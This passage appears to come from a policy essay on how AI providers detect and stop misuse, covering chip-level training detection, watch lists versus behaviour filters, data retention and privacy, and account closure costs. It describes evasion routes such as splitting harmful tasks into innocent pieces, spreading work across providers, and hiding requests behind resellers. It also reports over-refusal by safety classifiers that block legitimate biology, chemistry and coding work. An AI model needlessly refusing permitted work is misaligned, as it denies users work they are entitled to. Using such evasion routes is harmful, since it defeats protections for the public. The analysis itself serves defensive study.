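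Disguised training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 percent or better, because traffic between the chips reveals it. This is encouraging for rules about large training runs, but the biggest test used eight chips, and the November 2026 rule starts at about 760.

The false-positive rate is a bigger problem than it looks because it seems to apply to each 30-second stretch of readings, and a day contains 2,880 of them. A chip that only ran finished models would produce about 88 false flags a day. A provider would have to wait for a sustained pattern before acting on a flag, and even that wouldn't remove every error, since a job that is misclassified once may be misclassified all day.

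An alert that a customer is training a model is also no sign of danger by itself, because most training is lawful. It is useful when the customer had said it would only run finished models, or when the provider is checking the customer's total computing against a threshold. Alerts would help with customers who split a project among several providers, since each provider could recognise its own part as training before the providers shared information. Monitoring for training wouldn't reveal the model's purpose or who really owns the customer, and it would miss a lone offender who runs a downloaded model without training anything.

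The readings must also be genuine. A cloud company can trust its own machines, but a government that doesn't trust the company needs tamper-proof chips, which Rahman and Tajdari leave for others to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that separating training from use may eventually become harder and less informative, because developers increasingly improve models by having them compute more while in use.

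### A list and a behaviour filter compared

This illustration uses the provider from the earlier examples, which has 10 million customers, 100 of them dangerous. Its list-based screening stops 12 of the 100 and raises about 10,000 false alerts, which take ten minutes each to review.

The behaviour filter's figures are also invented. Over a year, it sends 60 of the dangerous customers and 0.2 percent of the harmless ones to reviewers. Each review takes half an hour because the reviewer has to read the account's history. Reviewers close 90 percent of the dangerous accounts they see.

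| Illustrative figures for one year | List alone | Filter alone | List, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Reviewer hours | 1,700 | 10,000 | 11,700 |
| Dangerous customers stopped | 12 | 54 | About 60 |
| Dangerous customers missed | 88 | 46 | About 40 |

The filter does better here mainly because it can detect people who are on no list. The result depends heavily on the figure of 60, which no provider knows for its own customers. If the filter sent fewer than 14 of the 100 to reviewers, the list would stop more people and require a sixth of the work.

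The combined figure assumes that the filter is as likely to catch the 12 people on the list as anyone else. On that assumption, adding the list stops five or six more customers and takes about 300 reviewer hours for each, compared with about 185 hours for each customer the filter stops by itself. Together, the filter and the list could stop as few as 54 customers, if the filter would have caught all 12 anyway, or as many as 66, if it would have missed them all.

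Two filters catch more together when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this inside Anthropic's system, where a probe and a small classifier agreed less about which attempts were most suspicious than two classifiers of the same kind did. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute.

A list and a behaviour filter differ most on a listed company that applies openly and asks for ordinary help, which the list can catch but the filter would not flag. Both fail to catch people who are careful about everything. A laboratory that has the resources to run thousands of false accounts can also make its requests look varied, and a lone offender who asks a dozen cautious questions is not on the list and does not stand out.

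The table also counts a customer stopped at sign-up the same as one stopped after six months, although stopping a customer later prevents less harm. A classifier that withholds an answer about a pathogen is as good as refusing the customer at sign-up, but an account review a week later may be too late to help.

### Who reads the conversations

Account review intrudes on privacy more than a passport check does, because it can expose everything a person has told a chatbot. In the example, employees would open the chat histories of about 20,000 harmless people to find 60 dangerous ones. Software could reduce the intrusion by giving reviewers only a summary of the suspicious part, but the summary might leave out the innocent explanation.

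Many business customers used to avoid such reviews through "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said it expected the policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business if competitors didn't follow.

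OpenAI instead kept zero retention for eligible businesses and developed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests and OpenAI's staff have no access to the content it keeps. Anthropic then announced its own compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this plan, a business can store its records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the records, and any alert goes to the customer's staff.

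This works well for a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password. But if the customer is a shell company set up to misuse the model, the alert goes to the offender. Anthropic offers the arrangement only to eligible customers, and the arrangement is safe only if Anthropic knows who they are.

Neither scheme covers ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already retained before the June policy. These subscribers therefore have less protection than a bank's legal department, though they are the people most likely to discuss an illness or a divorce.

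### Biologists and security testers

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that Anthropic's original system wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of a set of easier chemistry questions but 26 percent of graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't process the chemistry well enough to classify it correctly.

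Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and argues that a minor jailbreak will often give a user access only to these low-risk requests. At launch, the safeguards passed work to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but they did so for most requests about biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93 percent to 56 percent when the safeguards intervened. Some of that drop may come from how the testers scored questions that Fable 5 didn't answer itself.

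Safeguards can also make a model less useful to programmers. paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's published results, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark because of Fable's cyber safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to hacking.

Narrower triggers can remove much of this burden. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in the company's tests. After the change, most questions about symptoms or laboratory results reached Fable, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

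A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without missing many more dangerous ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models 844 biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent and 7 percent. Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either kind, so a low rate of false refusals does not by itself show that a model catches dangerous requests.

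For some work, reading requests more carefully will not be enough to tell legitimate use from misuse. Anthropic divides hacking-related requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Breaking into a network for a client is in the high-risk group, because the text of the request can be identical whether or not the client agreed. The two cases differ in who is asking and with what authority, so Anthropic, like OpenAI with Daybreak, relaxes the safeguards for vetted organisations. Biomedical organisations can now apply as well, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

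### Split tasks and hidden customers

A customer can get past a request classifier by dividing a harmful task into pieces that look innocent. The main defense is account review, and Anthropic cites these divided tasks as its reason for keeping data. A review of thirty days of records will still miss a customer who spreads the work over two months, and no provider's records include the pieces the customer sent to a competitor.

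Resellers also weaken account review by mixing many people's requests in one account. If 50 people share an account, their unrelated requests can hide a dangerous sequence or happen to look like one, and closing the account cuts off all 50. An honest company that builds a model into its product could label each user's requests with a code, so the provider could tell users apart without learning their names. A reseller that breaks the rules has no reason to label requests truthfully.

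Request classifiers don't have this weakness, because they treat a question about a nerve agent the same way whoever's account it comes through. For the same reason, they have to be strict with everyone.

### What happens after an alert

Closing an account ends the misuse only if the customer can't easily open another one. For someone who needs a large number of answers, the cost of starting again is roughly

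cost = (answers needed ÷ answers per account before it closes) × price of a new account

Suppose a laboratory wants 13 million answers, as many as MiniMax got from Claude, and the provider closes each account after 700. The laboratory needs about 18,600 accounts. If a throwaway account costs $1, the total is less than $20,000. If each account needs a bought identity at $50, the total is about $930,000. If the provider also closes accounts sooner, after 70 answers, the total is $9.3 million. These prices are invented and leave out what the laboratory pays for the answers, but they show that faster detection and stricter identity checks multiply each other's effect.

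The formula is little help against a lone offender who needs only ten answers, because one account is enough to get them. In that case, the provider depends on a classifier to withhold the answers, or on having the offender's name to give to the police.

Knowing a customer's name also helps the provider interpret an alert. If someone suddenly starts using an engineer's account to attack a hospital's network, the attacker may be the engineer or someone else who has the password. The provider can ask only if it has a reliable way to reach the account's real owner.
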